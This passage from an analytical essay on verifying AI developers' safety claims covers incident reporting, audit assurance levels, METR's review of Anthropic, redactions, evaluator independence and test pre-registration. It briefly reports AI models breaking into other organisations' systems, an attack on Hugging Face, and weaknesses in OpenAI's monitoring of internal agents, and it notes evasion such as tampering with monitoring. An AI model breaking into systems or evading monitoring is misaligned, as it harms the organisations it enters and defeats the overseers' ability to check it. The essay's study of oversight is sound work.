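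The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so they never start for a developer that never searches its logs. Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems from April, but the company didn't know until late July.

From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents without naming the companies. If it reports eight incidents, customers won't know which companies had them and could punish only the industry as a whole, which would be a very weak deterrent for any one developer.

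The Code has gaps too. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators but couldn't appoint any. A new Illinois law goes further. *Embedded Assessments* quotes it as requiring large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks both what the model can do and whether the developer's conduct complies with the law.

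### Reviewers with access

A developer can let an outside reviewer check whether it follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. In the simplest, an accounting firm reads the company's policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. This would not reveal a hidden breach, because those documents describe what staff are supposed to do. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and inspect codebases and monitoring systems. The company publishes a summary and delays some of its plans until it complies in the key areas.

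A review may also change conduct before anyone reads the report. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and that some tell reviewers about problems they haven't mentioned to senior management. But a compliance review doesn't establish that the framework is any good, because a company could pass by promising very little.

Reviews differ greatly in how hard they are to fool. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish four AI Assurance Levels:

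| Level | What the auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months with one system, plus some internal documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months of access to systems, logs, decision records and staff | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, and broken policies in the areas they examine | Problems in areas they don't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
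| 3. High | Years of access to everything, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

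In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if investment began soon. The second level is enough to detect selective reporting of test results, which readers of a system card can't detect, because the auditors can look at the testing logs and repeat some of the tests.

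An auditor's spot check is more likely to find a habitual breach than an exception. If staff review only 50 of the 1,000 actions flagged each day, as in the earlier example, an auditor who picks 20 of those actions at random is virtually certain to find some that nobody reviewed. But if a company sent 49 of its 50 deployments to its safety board and skipped one, an auditor who checks ten of them has only a 20% chance of finding the one it skipped. Rare incidents are even harder to find this way. An auditor who read 1,000 of the test runs that Anthropic searched would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six break-ins. For events like these, auditors need tools that search every record.

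### METR's work inside Anthropic

In the most informative test of this approach so far, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

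METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

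The public wording therefore understated the acceleration, although it didn't contradict Anthropic's central estimate. The difference mattered because a factor of two had a role in the company's risk assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

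Readers of the August report could not have discovered any of this themselves. At most, the previous report, from February, might have made them wary. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey that provided little information about the overall risk. Anthropic's visible record would otherwise have led outsiders to expect candour, since few companies publish as much about their own mistakes.

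The public can see METR's verdict but little of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly where.

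A committee of the British parliament has asked to see the material redacted from METR's report on Anthropic. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for the full report in confidence by December 11. He argues that a reason to withhold material from publication isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). His argument seems right if the committee can keep the material secure, because White's stated worry is about other AI developers.

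Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders would need that kind of check to verify a promise like OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20% of the computing power it had secured for controlling superintelligent AI.

The terms may be improving. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

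Evaluators have had less access at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days there investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Embedded Assessments*, they couldn't query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a separate three-week exercise, described by Bot Mutiny, the two organisations found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

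### Cost, secrecy and independence

The largest developers can easily afford a demanding audit. At $5 million a year, it would take a little over two hours of revenue at the rate Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026. Staff time is probably the larger burden, because the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often those the company can least spare. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the review and involving lawyers early. They also concede that some costs don't shrink with company size, so a full review may be too expensive for a small developer.

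Secrecy is a more serious concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one of their examples, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May, although it believes they got nothing sensitive.

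Developers can reduce this risk by keeping evaluators on their own premises and hardware, recording which files they open and limiting what they take away. Evaluators working on site may come across more secrets by accident, so *Embedded Assessments* also recommends supervision and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. A company has to weigh the remaining risk against the benefit of having evaluators find weaknesses before an attacker does. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security.

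It is harder for evaluators to be independent when the developer chooses them and can stop inviting them. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

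Doubts about an evaluator's independence weaken a favourable report more than an unfavourable one. Suppose an honest evaluator reports a problem at 80% of companies that broke their promise and, by mistake, at 5% of those that kept it. An unfavourable report is then 16 times as likely after a breach. If there is a 30% chance that the evaluator is too dependent on the company to report anything bad, the two rates fall to 56% and 3.5%, but the ratio is still 16. However, an outsider who initially saw a 20% chance of a breach would lower it to 5% after a favourable report from an evaluator known to be honest, but only to 10% after one from the doubtful evaluator.

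Even the doubtful evaluator would be much better than none. In the model of lost trust, with a discount factor of 0.9, its reports could deter a breach worth up to 3.6 periods of trust. The honest evaluator's reports could deter one worth up to 4.7, while the model gives no deterrence for a breach that stays hidden. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. At their third level, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

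In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that companies make few claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Access to a company isn't enough for an auditor to verify a claim of that kind. This is a strong objection to certificates that a model is "safe", but a weaker one to narrower checks, such as whether staff reviewed the alerts or the safety board approved a deployment. For the broader questions, Cotra's argument is a reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other researchers can dispute the evaluator's judgement.

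A company with something to hide could refuse to let evaluators in, but the public can see a refusal. Every developer can invite an evaluator, so a failure to do so has no innocent explanation like the one for silence in Dye's model, where a company may have nothing to disclose. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, and anyone can check whether the evaluators' reports appear.

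### Registering tests before running them

A public register could expose some withheld safety test results without inspectors. A developer would enter each important test before running it, stating the model, the method and the date by which it will publish the result. If the result does not appear by that date, anyone can see that it is missing. Outsiders would still not know about tests the developer never registered, or whether it had run a test privately and registered it only after seeing a good score.

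Medicine has used such registers for years, with mixed success. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completing the trial. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and either on time or late for 64%. Regulators could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for failing to report, but at the time they had not fined anyone. The register made these breaches easy to count, but many sponsors were evidently not deterred.

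Some researchers also change a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) found discrepancies between the registered and published main outcomes in 46 of 147 properly registered trials (31%). Without the register, readers would have had little chance of noticing these discrepancies.

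There is some evidence that registration makes researchers report their results more honestly. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Of those published before 2000, when researchers began to register such trials, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) of the later ones. The drop is large, but registration may not explain all of it, since the easiest improvements in treatment may already have been found.

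AI developers run far more tests than drug companies run trials, so registering every test would be impractical. They could instead register the tests they will use to decide whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. If the method is dangerous to reveal, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the test plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan, and show the plan itself to an auditor later. The register would have to show how many fingerprints each company had filed. Otherwise a company could file twenty plans and reveal only the nine whose tests went well.

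From 2005, medical journals gave researchers a reason to register their trials by refusing to publish new ones that hadn't been registered from the start. Customers and rating organisations could adopt a similar rule and give developers no credit for a reassuring result unless they had registered the test in advance.
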